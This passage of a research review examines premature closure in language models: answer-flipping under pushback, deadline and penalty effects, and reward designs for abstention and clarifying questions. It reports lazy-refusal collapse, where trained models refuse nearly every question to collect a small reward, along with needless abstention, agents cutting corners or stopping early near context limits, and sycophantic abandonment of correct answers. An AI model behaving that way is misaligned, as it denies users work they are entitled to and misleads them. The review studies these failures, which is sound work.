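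Another language model then searched the working for logical flaws. On a set of common-sense questions, it found 0.47 flaws per response in the prematurely confident group and 0.17 in the other. The gap was much smaller on two of the other three sets, such as graduate-level science questions (2.78 against 2.50). The flaw counts also depend on debatable judgments. One question asked what a man who thinks of criminal justice as a computer program might not like. The tested model reasoned that he would favour a "control model" and answered "manual". Gai and colleagues present this as a contradiction, but the answer appears to fit the reasoning.

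Their training experiments are more relevant to the effect of rewards. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a number puzzle, such as reaching 936 from 467, 55 and 524, and rewarded correct final answers. Some versions of the model stopped writing out their working. When the researchers told one of these versions to write out its reasoning, it solved 59 of 100 puzzles, compared with 98 for a version that had continued to write out its working. Rewarding only the final answer can therefore teach a model to skip steps it needs.

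The researchers then changed the reward to penalize correct responses if the model was able to give the right answer too early. This raised accuracy on hard puzzles by 24 points, which is good evidence that settling early had been lowering it.

Rewards aren't the only source of the pattern, however. Before doing any reinforcement learning of their own, Gai and colleagues found more early confidence in larger Qwen3 models than in smaller ones. They describe larger models as more prone to premature confidence, but a larger model may also know more of the chemistry answers without working them out, and answering those questions immediately would not be a fault.

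### Agents that settle on a course

A poor first search can affect every later step an agent takes. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, looked for signs of this inside Llama 3.1 70B as it searched for answers to 100 HotpotQA questions. They ran each question ten times and recorded the model's internal activity at the fourth step of each run. They measured commitment as the average cosine similarity of that activity between runs, and compared it with how much the number of steps varied across the ten runs.

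The correlation was −0.35, so runs that looked alike internally at step four tended to behave alike overall. That similarity accounts for about 12% of the differences in variability between questions. The correlation was stronger in some other tests, reaching −0.83 for the same model on a set of yes-or-no questions.

Much of the link between internal similarity and variability can be explained by the runs having read the same documents. Similarity between the retrieved texts predicted variability better (−0.63), and once Mehta and Datta controlled for it, internal similarity no longer made a significant difference. The link was also absent on the hard HotpotQA questions, where settling on an answer too soon would presumably matter most.

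The measure detects stability but not error. Ten runs may agree because the evidence is clear or because they all made the same mistake. Average similarity was 0.90 for questions the agent usually got right and 0.93 for those where it kept giving the same wrong answer, a difference that chance could easily explain.

The researchers also told the agent, at step three, to commit to a strategy. This reduced variability by 28% compared with neutral filler text of the same length, but the reduction compared with the ordinary agent was not significant. The instruction did not make the agent more accurate. Accuracy was 90.8% with the instruction, 90.2% with the filler and 92.3% with neither.

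These results do not show an agent ignoring contrary evidence, because the experiment compares separate runs rather than tracking changes within a run. A test for freezing would need to give an agent a document that contradicts its working answer and check whether it revises that answer.

### Giving way to pushback

If models held firmly to their answers, a user who merely expressed doubt would have little effect. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tested this with small open models by separating a user's disagreement from any answer the user supplied. Qwen2.5-7B first answered 200 TriviaQA questions and got 119 right. The table shows how it responded to different second messages.

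| User's second message | Right answers lost (of 119) | Wrong answers fixed (of 81) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks again, briefly | 12 | 4 |
| Says the answer is wrong, with no alternative | 71 | 12 |
| States a wrong answer | 77 | 1 |
| States the right answer | 10 | 57 |

An empty objection made the model abandon 60% of its correct answers. Tran also cites the FlipFlop experiment, in which asking "Are you sure?" made models change their answers and lowered their accuracy.

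Lack of knowledge explains the 81 wrong answers better than freezing does, although they look more like freezing because the model also kept them when asked to answer again. It got all 81 questions wrong again in a fresh chat, where it had no earlier answer to hold on to, but this was expected because it was set to choose the most probable token each time. When the user offered the option of abstaining, the model abstained on 94% of these questions, and when the user supplied the right answer, it accepted it on 75% to 95%, depending on the wording. It also abstained on 62% of the questions it had answered correctly, so it did not hold firmly to those answers either.

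Similarly, a retrieved sentence that contained the answer fixed 67% to 76% of persistent errors across four models, while one without it fixed at most 12%.

Phi-4, a Microsoft model, gives way less easily. When the user disagreed and supplied an answer, it accepted 50 corrections and gave up only 8 right answers for wrong ones. That is close to how a model should behave, and it shows that a model can be open to correction without accepting whatever the user says.

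### Why the human pattern fits badly

Kruglanski's theory allows for both yielding and stubbornness, as with the mock jurors, who yielded before they formed a firm opinion and resisted afterwards. Gemma's switching points look a little like that boundary, since it changed its answer below a certain confidence and kept it above. But any sensible reasoner is harder to move when more confident, and Gemma's switching points were too high, so it changed its answer in many cases where it should have kept it. Even when it could see its own answer, it gave too much weight to opposing advice, which a frozen person would discount.

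The effect of the empty objection is even harder to reconcile with the theory. Someone with a strong need for closure should resist giving up an answer when nobody has offered a replacement, but Qwen gave up most of its correct answers after an objection that offered none.

A simpler explanation is that models respond strongly to what a conversation states outright and too weakly to what it only implies. A model told "That's wrong" doesn't have to infer anything, but it has to work out for itself that a remark about melting snowballs contradicts its earlier answer. This would account for much of the difference between the experiments, though not for why Gemma responded differently depending on whose answer it was. The experiments also used different models and tasks, so a proper test would give one model the same correction both explicitly and by implication.

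Training could plausibly lead a model to answer too soon and then drop the answer too easily, whereas people who seize on an answer then freeze, or hold on to it. Binary grading rewards a model for committing to an answer. Tran reviews research on sycophancy that traces models' habit of agreeing with users partly to human judges who preferred agreement. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences might also explain why models overreact to opposing advice, though they did not test models without such training.

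## Whether time pressure, threat and the cost of error affect models as they affect people

People settle questions sooner when they are hurried and later when they fear a serious mistake. If a model's early answers came from something like a need for closure, the same conditions should change how often it commits to an answer. Each condition has a rough counterpart for a language model.

| Condition | Usual effect on people | Counterpart in a model | Main weakness of the analogy |
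|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | They settle sooner | A cut-off on reasoning tokens | The model gets no warning, so it can't hurry |
| Deadline | They settle sooner | A visible count of the tokens left | Developers train models to finish before it runs out |
| Deadline | They settle sooner | A penalty for length during training | The pressure comes before the task, not during it |
| Fatigue | They settle sooner | A very long session | Models also lose coherence in long sessions |
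| Threat | Mixed | A prompt about shutdown or replacement | The model may not treat shutdown as a loss |
| Costly errors | They settle later | A stated penalty for wrong answers | The model loses only points |

### Cutting the reasoning short

Kirichenko and colleagues stopped the reasoning model s1.1 after 512, 768, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens of reasoning and forced it to begin its final answer. Larger budgets raised accuracy and generally lowered abstention. If the model had behaved like hurried people, it would have abstained least under the tightest limit. On one set of maths problems with missing information, it abstained less as the budget grew, and on another the extra reasoning brought no improvement. R1 Distill showed the same trend. Results for o1 were mixed, but the researchers could adjust only its "reasoning effort" setting, whose workings they couldn't see.

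This method interrupts the model without announcing a limit, so it tests the effect of having less time to think, but not of knowing that time is short.

Reasoning models tend to mention missing information early in their working and then assume a value for it, so a short limit may increase abstention by stopping them before they make the assumption. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that training rewards biased the models toward definite, confident answers. An interrupted model may also abstain just because it hasn't finished the calculation. If so, short limits should increase abstention on questions that do have answers too.

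### Penalties for length

Tsvilodub and colleagues applied the pressure during training. They trained four reasoning models, three with about 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, to answer solvable questions and abstain on unanswerable ones. One version of the reward gave 1 for a correct response and subtracted 0.0001 for each token of reasoning beyond a free allowance. Past that allowance, another 1,000 tokens of reasoning raise the expected reward only if they increase the chance of a correct response by more than 10 percentage points.

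Another version penalized only the reasoning after the model first mentioned missing information. If the first mention came in sentence 10 of 40, the remaining 75% counted as redundant and subtracted 0.375 points, while a correct response added 0.5.

| Training reward | Reasoning tokens, unanswerable questions | Reasoning tokens, answerable questions | Change in accuracy on answerable questions |
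|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 1,261 | 1,055 | |
| Correctness only | 1,170 | 1,068 | −2 points |
| Correctness and overall length | 243 | 275 | −9 points |
| Correctness and redundant reasoning | 591 | 689 | −3 points |

All three rewards made the models abstain more often, instead of guessing, when a question lacked the information needed to answer it. The penalty on overall length also made them less accurate on answerable questions, much as hurry makes people less accurate.

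The rise in abstention is weak evidence about time pressure, because about 60% of the training questions were unanswerable and every reward gave credit for abstaining on them. Abstention rose even under the reward for correctness alone, which barely shortened the reasoning. Under a length penalty, abstaining is also a quick way to earn the reward. If every training question had an answer, as in Song and colleagues' maths training, a length penalty would favour quick answers. That would more closely match the human experiments, in which participants usually had to give a judgment.

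*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) presents another method that increased abstention and reduced the tokens spent on unanswerable questions by 30% to 50% on average. Accuracy on answerable questions stayed about the same. Shorter reasoning and more abstention again occurred together, but the abstention may have caused the shorter reasoning, because a model that decides to abstain has less left to work out.

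### Asking more when effort is low

Claude Code has an effort setting that controls how much work Claude does on a request. *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (Hallie, 2026) reports that at lower effort, Claude tends to ask the user for more context rather than use tokens to work something out. At higher effort, it reads more files, runs more tests and does more work before checking in with the user.

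Claude at low effort behaves only partly as people do. It reads fewer files, much as the tired students in Webster and colleagues' experiment asked for fewer pages about a job candidate. Hallie advises users to raise the effort setting if Claude got something wrong because it skipped a file or abandoned a change halfway. But a person who wants to be finished would also be expected to ask fewer questions, and Claude at low effort asks more.

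The difference makes sense if the setting mainly teaches Claude to save tokens, because a clarifying question takes very few tokens and leaves the work of answering to the user. Hallie explains that Anthropic trained the model to behave differently at each effort level, so the behaviour may reflect that training more than any general response to pressure. The post gives no figures for how often Claude asks at each level.

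### Agents that wrap up early

The closest match to human hurry occurs when agents are running out of context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. A long programming job can fill it. Anthropic reports that some models start wrapping up their work too early as they approach what they treat as the limit. Developers call this "context anxiety", although the reports describe behaviour and give no evidence of a feeling.

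Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the best-known case. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers at Cognition, a company that makes programming agents, saw it summarize its work and make quicker decisions as it neared the limit of its context window. It sometimes cut corners or left tasks unfinished even when it had plenty of space left. Anthropic found that summarizing the earlier conversation to free up space did not solve the problem, so its engineers had to start a new agent with an empty context window and handover notes.

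Stopping early with plenty of space left suggests that the model's estimate of the remaining space matters, as well as the difficulty of working with a long text. Anthropic's *Task budgets*, a guide to a feature that shows Claude a running count of its remaining tokens, provides further evidence. If a developer's program makes that count fall too fast, Claude finishes earlier than the real budget requires, much as a person might hurry because a clock is fast.

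The behaviour also changes quickly between models. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that it was gone when engineers ran Claude Opus 4.5 in the same set-up, which made the fresh starts unnecessary. But it has not disappeared from all models. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* notes that this 2026 model occasionally suggests a new session or trims its own work in very long sessions, most often when it can see a countdown. Telling the model that it has ample space helps. For newer models, Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists finishing long tasks among the behaviours to adjust for in Claude Fable 5.2, and early stopping among those in Claude Haiku 5.5.

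Anthropic warns that Claude may reduce the task, stop partway or decline to start when its budget is clearly too small, such as 20,000 tokens for several hours of programming. An agent closes prematurely if it skips a test and presents its program as finished, but not if it reports partial work and offers to hand it over. Declining to start isn't premature closure either, and may be the right choice if the model can't finish.

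These are developers' observations, without rates or comparisons in which only the countdown changed. They are still good evidence that an apparent shortage of space can hurry some models.

### Praise for decisiveness

People took fewer looks at a blurred digit after experimenters told them that intelligent people form clear opinions. Developers sometimes instruct models more directly. Anthropic offers a sample prompt for cases where Claude Opus 4.6 thinks for too long, which tells it to "choose an approach and commit to it" and not to revisit the decision unless new information contradicts its reasoning. Another tells Claude to infer the most useful action when a user's intent is unclear, while a third tells it to hold off from making changes instead.

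A model that commits to an answer after such an instruction is doing what the developer asked, so its answer would be poor evidence of a closure motive. To copy the human experiment more closely, researchers could tell the model that intelligent assistants form clear opinions, without asking it to form one, and then count its clarifying questions.

### Threat

The obvious counterpart to a personal threat is telling the model that its developer will shut it down or replace it. This resembles the human case only if the model treats shutdown as a loss. The model's statements are weak evidence of that, because it has learned from a great deal of human writing about fear of death.

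The experiments on reasoning limits and stated penalties did not include a threat of shutdown, and the reports of models wrapping up early concern limited space. None of this evidence shows whether such a threat makes models commit to an answer sooner.

The wording of the threat would matter in a test. "We will shut you down if you answer wrongly" attaches a penalty to error, so a model that abstained more might just be responding to that incentive. "We will shut you down tomorrow" applies whatever the model answers, so it gives the model no reason to treat an ambiguous question about the Giants differently. If this second threat changed how often the model asked which team the user meant, incentives for answering could not explain the change. Researchers could also look for internal activity associated with fear, then strengthen it to see whether the model asks fewer questions. The second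 step is needed because the activity might have no effect on whether the model commits to one interpretation.

### Telling models the price of a mistake

The cost of error is easier to test, because a researcher can state it in the prompt. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2, on questions from school maths, medical exams and graduate-level science. In the prompt, they offered 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for "I don't know", and set the penalty for a wrong answer at 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. They also told the model to maximize its expected score. A control prompt mentioned no penalty.

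The rule for when to answer requires a model to be 50% confident when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 and 99% confident when it is 100. On the school maths problems, the models almost never abstained at any penalty. On the medical questions, they never chose "I don't know" in about 70,000 responses, although they got between 6% and 36% of the questions wrong.

Those errors would greatly lower scores at the highest penalty, 100 points per wrong answer. A model that answers every question and gets 6% wrong scores 0.94 − 0.06 × 100 = −5.06 per question on average, and one that gets 36% wrong scores −35.4. Both would do better by declining every question. But at a penalty of 5, the more accurate model scores 0.64 by answering everything, so its failure to abstain is a clear mistake only at the higher penalties.

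Some models did abstain more under a penalty on the science questions, which were much harder. GPT-4o abstained on 4.9% of them with no stated penalty and 20.8% with a penalty of 100, while DeepSeek's chat model went from 1.6% to 10.9%. People's behavior changes in the same direction, but the models' changes are far too small, since even the most accurate model got only 74% of the science questions right without a penalty, well short of 99%.

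Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a habit of answering that prompts can't override. The medical results fit this explanation, but so would extreme overconfidence. If a model estimated that it was 99.5% likely to be right on every question, answering would still maximize its estimated reward at a penalty of 100. Separating these explanations would require each model's confidence on each question. The prompt may also have encouraged answering, since it told the model to "provide an answer that maximizes the expected reward".

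One of Mohamadi and colleagues' examples is hard to explain by overconfidence. DeepSeek's chat model was asked a question about two people's salaries that stated a raise for only one of them. It noted the ambiguity and the five-point penalty, wrote "I don't know" as the safest response, and then gave a figure anyway. Mohamadi and colleagues count the figure as wrong, but it is correct if both salaries rose by the same percentage, which is a natural way to read the question. The model therefore reversed its decision to abstain, but its guess may have been a good one.

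A stated penalty for a wrong answer can also produce needless caution. With the penalty set at 25, DeepSeek R1 was asked a simple question about how many kittens a family had. The family had adopted 7 kittens, one of its cats had three times that number, and another had 12, which makes 40. The model considered other readings of the question and abstained.

Newer models appear to respond more strongly to scoring rules. For example, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining on factual questions when the prompt gave credit only for correct answers, which a fixed habit of answering can't explain. But GPT-5-nano's decisions showed that a model can respond to a rule without following it exactly.

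A further experiment suggests that it is hard to teach a model how much to adjust its caution to the penalty for errors. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on maths problems whose prompts stated a penalty for errors, chosen at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10. Its abstention rate differed by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties. When they trained a separate model for each penalty, the difference was 34 points. A model trained only on the average penalty of 3.6 did slightly better than the one trained on the mixture. The mixed training had mostly taught the model a single level of caution, which it adjusted slightly to the stated penalty.

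### Greater importance and greater effort

People also search longer when errors matter more. Tsvilodub and colleagues compared this effect in people and models. Their human participants could earn extra points and a small bonus on questions marked as important, and spent about 13% longer on those than on questions with no stated importance. They were probably also more accurate on the important questions than on those marked as unimportant, mainly because they did better on questions that had an answer.

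When the prompt described the task as very important and asked for detailed reasoning, the 4-billion-parameter models wrote an average of 293 more tokens on unanswerable questions and 160 more on answerable ones. This resembles the human response, but the models may have written more only because the prompt asked for detail. The experiments with reasoning limits also showed that longer reasoning doesn't make a model more likely to abstain.

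Danger described in the question may affect a model more than scoring points announced in a prompt. That would fit the lower rate of premature answers to urgent medical questions in Handler and colleagues' test, although the scoring rules also differed.

### One motive or several learned responses

A hard limit on reasoning tended to increase abstention, low effort made Claude ask more questions, and a shrinking token count made some models cut corners and others decline the task. Separate responses learned in training explain these results better than a single wish for an answer, which should have made models commit more under every kind of pressure. The human pattern holds best for agents that appear to be short of space and, to a limited extent, for penalties on hard questions.

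People under pressure also hold on to an answer more firmly once they have reached it, but none of these experiments gave a model contrary evidence after it had answered under pressure. Researchers could test this by adding a token countdown or a penalty for errors to Kumaran and colleagues' method, which shows or hides a model's first answer. If the model kept its visible answer more often with a countdown than without one, given the same advice and initial confidence, that would be the first sign of freezing under pressure.

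## Training models to wait for enough information

If a model commits to answers less readily after its developers change the reward, then the reward at least partly determines when it commits. This doesn't show that an earlier reward made it answer too early. The model could have learned that habit from example conversations in which the assistant always answers, and a new reward for asking questions could counteract it.

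The clearest experiments train copies of one model on the same questions and change only the reward. Many remedies also change the questions or add worked examples, so any of these changes could explain the improvement.

### Rewarding abstention

Song and colleagues found that models abstained less after training on solvable maths problems. They then repeated the training with a tenth of the problems replaced by unanswerable ones. They kept the same reward formula, but "I don't know" could now earn a point. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 85% of a set of human-written unanswerable problems. The original model refused 30%, and the model trained only on solvable problems refused 8%.

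This is good evidence that the standard training lowered abstention because it never rewarded abstaining. It doesn't explain why the model refused only 30% of these problems before that training.

The new mixture also made the model somewhat less accurate on problems that had answers:

| Test | Standard training | With 10% unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|
| School maths | 90% | 85% |
| MATH-500 (varied maths problems) | 72% | 72% |
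| Undergraduate maths | 23% | 19% |
| 2023 competition problems | 57% | 50% |

The right proportion depended on the model. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, refused only 4% of the human-written problems after training on the 10% mixture and needed a mixture of about 30% to learn to abstain. Some of the accuracy loss may come from faulty data. In a manual check, only about 87% of the rewrites had worked as intended, and rewarding a model for refusing a solvable problem teaches it to give up too easily.

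Mohamadi and colleagues used the scoring rule from their prompts, which penalises wrong answers, as the training reward. They trained separate copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on the same difficult maths problems, varying the penalty between copies.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 11% | almost none |
| 1 | 88% | 6% | 6% |
| 10 | 63% | 3% | 34% |

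A penalty of 1 removed about five wrong answers for each right answer it lost. Raising the penalty to 10 lost about seven more right answers for each further error it prevented. That is worthwhile only if an error does more than seven times as much harm as a right answer does good. The copies differed in little besides the penalty, so this is strong evidence that the reward controls how readily a model answers. But every problem had one correct answer, so the models were learning to judge their own ability, not whether a request was clear.

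A bare "I don't know" also leaves the user to work out what is missing. *Abstain-R1* rewards a model with 0.3 for abstaining on an unanswerable question and another 0.7 for correctly explaining why it can't be answered, for instance that it asks for x² + y without defining y. On a solvable question, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and abstaining earns −1.

Suppose a model gets 60% of solvable questions right. If it can explain what is missing, abstaining has a higher expected reward than answering once the question is more than about 62% likely to be unanswerable, compared with 84% if it can't.

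The resulting 3-billion-parameter model refused 68% of unanswerable questions, up from 9%, and correctly explained the problem in 55% of cases, up from almost none. It also refused 20% of the answerable questions, barely more than the original model's 19%. Without the penalty for needless refusals, that figure was 36%.

However, much of this improvement didn't require a reward. Fine-tuning on worked examples alone raised refusals of unanswerable questions to 52%, and putting five examples in the original model's prompt raised them to 59%. The original model evidently already had much of the necessary ability.

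### When models refuse everything

Rewards for abstaining can also teach a model to stop answering. In another experiment by Mohamadi and colleagues, a 1.7-billion-parameter model was trained on logic puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. With a penalty of 20 for errors, it eventually abstained on every puzzle. With a penalty of 10, it abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles about 80 steps into training, but on only 10% by step 300.

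A model can sometimes earn the most reward by saying "I don't know" to every question. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave models 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and an adjustable reward for "I don't know". A 2-billion-parameter model got about 47% of medical multiple-choice questions right, so answering all of them would earn an average of about −0.06 per question. When "I don't know" earned 0.3, the model gave that reply every time. It could have earned more by answering some questions only if it could tell which of its answers were likely to be right.

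A 4-billion-parameter model with more knowledge abstained on 41% of the questions under the same reward. Its wrong answers fell from 27% to 10%, but its right answers also fell, from 65% to 48%. These rates are approximate because the test had only about 100 questions.

In other cases, models give up even though trying would earn much more. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained an agent to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. A right answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned 0. With no reward for refusing, the agent learned to answer 49% of questions correctly. When refusing earned 0.05, it refused 99.9% of the time.

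Zhang and colleagues call this "lazy refusal". Refusing takes a few words, but answering correctly takes several successful searches, which the agent had not yet learned to carry out. It therefore found the small, certain reward for refusing before the larger one for answering correctly. An agent that was first trained on example searches refused only 24% of questions, even when refusing earned a reward of 0.2.

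The researchers also made the refusal reward depend on the question. They measured how often an ordinary trained agent answered each question correctly, called this rate p, and set the basic reward for refusing to

1 − p^γ,

where a smaller γ encourages the agent to try. With γ at 0.2, refusing a question that the agent gets right 30% of the time earns about 0.21, less than the 0.30 it can expect from answering. If its success rate is 5%, refusing earns 0.45. The program also lowers these rewards when the agent refuses more often than expected.

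For the agent that had studied examples, this method raised accuracy on attempted questions from 56% to 66%, while the share of all questions it answered correctly fell only from 55% to 53%. A fixed refusal reward of 0.2 produced nearly the same accuracy on attempted questions, but the agent answered only 49% of all questions correctly.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action*, explain mathematically why a model can get stuck refusing. Suppose it answers with probability P. Both the push from the reward and the pull back toward the starting model are proportional to

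P × (1 − P).

This product is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand attempts. A model that hardly ever answers therefore has almost no chance to learn that answering would earn more reward, and the pull back toward the starting model is just as weak.

In their analysis, this collapse also requires that answering everything loses points on average, and that what the model learns from hard questions carries over to easy ones. They tested the prediction on 500 questions that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could answer. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering them fell from nearly 100% to below 1%. When they forced it to answer, it was still right at least 94% of the time. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, and the model kept answering the easy ones.

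A 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as fast, answered almost nothing for about 6,000 steps and then recovered. Che and colleagues deliberately chose training questions on which answering everything would lose points, so these experiments don't show how often a developer would encounter the problem.

They also found that a common training method can cancel the effect of the penalty's size. The method compares several attempts at a question and rescales their rewards by how much those rewards vary. If seven out of eight attempts abstain and one is wrong, the wrong one gets a rescaled score of about −2.65 whether the penalty was 1 or 9. A model that rarely answers will then learn to answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right, even if the developer set the penalty so that it should answer only above 90%.

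The opposite failure, in which a model guesses when it should abstain, has a similar cause. On open-ended maths problems, Jha and colleagues' smaller model originally said "I don't know" in only about 0.03% of its responses. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that occurs, and after training the model never abstained. When the researchers added an earlier stage of fine-tuning on examples in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the answers, the model abstained on 39% of problems after reinforcement learning. A model may therefore keep guessing under a reward that favours abstaining because it never produces an abstention to be rewarded.

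### Rewarding accurate confidence

Che and colleagues propose having the model answer every question during training and report its confidence. The developer then sets a confidence threshold, and the finished system withholds answers that fall below it. Because abstaining isn't an option during training, the model can't learn to abstain on every question.

The reward for each response is

2y + 1 − (y − c)²,

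where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the reported confidence. The squared term is the Brier score, which favours honest confidence.

The Brier score alone can reward a deliberately wrong answer more than an honest attempt. A model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% would earn an average of 0.79 from the part of the reward that scores confidence. If it gave a deliberately wrong answer and reported 0%, it would earn 1. The extra 2 points for a right answer raise the average for an honest attempt to 1.39, which removes this incentive.

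With this reward, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's confidence passed the threshold on about 80% of questions, up from 47%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The researchers measured confidence from the model's internal activity, so they didn't test whether the model would state the same confidence in words.

Damani and colleagues trained models with a reward that combines correctness and a Brier score. Mohamadi and colleagues compared a model trained in a similar way with their own, which had learned to abstain. The two performed equally well when errors had no penalty, but the abstaining model did better when errors were penalized, especially at high penalties. The choice between the methods still isn't settled. Learning to abstain can work well when it doesn't collapse, while learning to report confidence lets a developer change the confidence threshold without retraining.

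### Rewarding useful questions

If a model reports 60% confidence in its answer about the Giants, it is still unclear which team the user meant. Training the model to ask which one requires a reward that depends on the user's reply, as the double-turn preference labels described earlier do.

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, present a reward called CIGAsk. One of their examples uses a company's accounts for 2018 and 2019. The user asks for the operating loss carryforward, meaning past losses that the company can set against future tax, but doesn't say which year. The reward has three parts:

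- The final answer earns up to 1, depending on how many words it shares with the right answer.
- Each clarifying question earns 0.3 times its information gain, which measures how much the user's reply helps.
- The model gains 0.3 if it asks about an ambiguous request. It loses 0.3 if it answers an ambiguous request without asking, or if it asks about a clear one. Answering a clear request directly earns nothing extra.

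To calculate the information gain, a frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the right answer with and without the user's reply:

information gain = log P(right answer, with the reply) − log P(right answer, without it).

Suppose the model asks "Which period are you asking about?", the user replies "as of December 31, 2019", and this doubles the probability of the right answer. The gain is log 2 ≈ 0.69, so the question earns about 0.21. If the model instead made a vague request for more context and the user just repeated the original question, the request would earn almost nothing.

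The copy must stay frozen so its estimates don't change as the model learns. When Li and colleagues used the current model instead, it asked about only 23% of ambiguous requests, and its final answers got much worse.

They tested the method on questions about financial tables, 16% of which were ambiguous. Before reinforcement learning, a 7-billion-parameter model that they had fine-tuned on example conversations never asked anything. They then trained it with different parts of the reward:

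| Reward | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear | Answer score (out of 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 9% | 4% | 0.68 |
| Answer and information gain | 17% | 4% | 0.74 |
| Answer and asking bonus | 76% | 17% | 0.74 |
| All three | 87% | 26% | 0.80 |

This is strong evidence that the reward can control how often a model asks questions. Rewarding only the final answer produced few questions, even when a user was available to reply. But that reward didn't cause the original lack of questions, because the model already asked none when this stage of training began.

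The complete reward also encouraged needless questions. Clear requests were so much more common than ambiguous ones that, at these rates, about 60% of the conversations in which the model asked a question would not have needed one. Asking about a clear request carries a penalty, but before the program rescales the rewards, a reply that makes the right answer more than 2.7 times as likely adds enough reward to offset it. The simulated user knew exactly what the original question meant, so its replies may often have been that helpful.

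The model sometimes asked a question and then made up a plausible answer itself, without waiting for the user. This failure was about twice as common in the version without the asking bonus.

Zhao and colleagues, who built AskBench, score the model with a checklist of missing details instead of information gain. Before the last turn, the model earns 1 for asking about every missing detail, earns 0.8 for asking about only some, and loses 0.8 for asking about none. It loses 2 if it answers before the last turn. On the last turn, it earns 1 for a right answer, loses 1 for a wrong one, and loses 2 for asking another question.

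The checklist makes it easy to see what a question left out, but it treats every missing detail as worth asking about. A model that correctly guesses an obvious detail and answers early still loses 2 points. By contrast, CIGAsk gives little credit for a reply that barely changes the probability of the right answer. The checklist reward could also encourage a model to spread its questions over more turns. If the program adds up the rewards from each turn, asking about two details separately earns 1.6, while asking about both at once earns 1.

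### Deciding when an investigation is finished

Investigators have to decide what probably happened and whether the evidence establishes it. In *Not Until the Evidence Says So*, Bi, Wang and Ma (2026) built a dataset called Nautil to train and test models on the second decision. Of its 731 cases, 412 are investigations of vehicle defects or of aircraft, rail, maritime and chemical accidents, and 319 are incidents on a company's computer servers.

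The model starts with a short description, a few items of evidence and a list of neutral titles for the remaining items. It can request up to 12 items at a time over as many as 15 turns. It must then close the case with a conclusion, or leave it open and say what is missing. For accident and defect cases, the correct decision depends on whether the official report determined the cause.

In one case, a small aircraft twice failed to climb, then took off a third time and hit trees. A later test found a weak engine cylinder, but nobody had supervised the test and the maintenance records were unavailable. Investigators officially found a partial loss of engine power for undetermined reasons. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3.5-9B reported an engine failure and closed the case. Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote that the reason for the weak cylinder could not be determined, but still closed the case. After fine-tuning,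 Qwen left the case open and mentioned the missing records.

Bi and colleagues used three tests, because a model can make the right decision for a bad reason:

- Closure accuracy is the average of two rates: how often a model closes cases it should close, and how often it leaves open those it should not. Aviation and vehicle-defect cases from two American agencies mostly end without a cause, while those from the other safety boards mostly end with one. A rule that looks only at the source scores 83.0, so the researchers also measured accuracy within each source, where that rule scores 50.
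- Evidence dependence compares two versions of a case. One lacks the evidence that supports the conclusion, and the other lacks the same number of less important items. A model that relies on the evidence should close the case less often when its support is missing.
- Conclusion and gap quality depends on a language model's judgment of whether the answer identifies the cause, presents a mere suggestion as established, and correctly describes what is missing.

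The main results come from 64 accident and defect cases, 23 of which a model should close.

| Model | Closure accuracy | Accuracy within sources | Drop in closing without the supporting evidence | Answers that overstate the evidence | Right cause, not overstated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 49.9 | 48.2 | 6 points | 97% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 79.3 | 77.0 | 7 points | 91% | 9% |
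| Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuned | 69.2 | 60.4 | 26 points | 35% | 43% |
| The same, after reinforcement learning | 83.3 | 74.1 | 16 points | 38% | 36% |

Gemini identified the right cause in 84% of cases, but it settled on a cause in 17 of the 41 cases that the official reports had left undetermined. The measured rate of overstatement depends heavily on which model judges the answers. GPT-6 Sol, which produced the figures in the table, judged that Gemini overstated the evidence in 91% of its answers, while Claude Sonnet 5 judged that it did so in 55%. Both judges found far less overstatement in the fine-tuned model.

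GPT-6 Sol, which had access to the official conclusions, wrote example investigations for fine-tuning the Qwen model. Training on them raised the share of the model's causal claims supported by evidence it had read from 26% to 78%, but the share of cases in which it identified the right cause rose only from 54% to 56%. The model also became too cautious, closing only 45% of the cases it should have closed.

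When Bi and colleagues fine-tuned a model without the examples of unfinished cases, it never left a case open and overstated the evidence in 84% of its answers. Training examples alone can therefore make a model settle every case, even without a reward for doing so.

The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning. It received 1 for correctly deciding whether to close a case or leave it open and −1 for deciding wrongly, with small deductions for faults such as citing evidence it hadn't read. After training, the model closed 81% of the cases it should have closed and left 85% of the others open. Its accuracy of 83.3% only matches that of the source-only rule, but it also improved within sources, so it wasn't just recognizing where a case came from. These scores may be slightly too high because the researchers used 22 of the 64 test cases to help choose the final version.

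The reward also weakened some habits the model had learned in fine-tuning. The model discussed alternative explanations in 17% of its answers, down from 38%, and still closed 61% of the cases from which the researchers had removed the supporting evidence. This behavior resembles premature closure as physicians define it. The reward penalized closing a case wrongly but gave no credit for considering alternatives.

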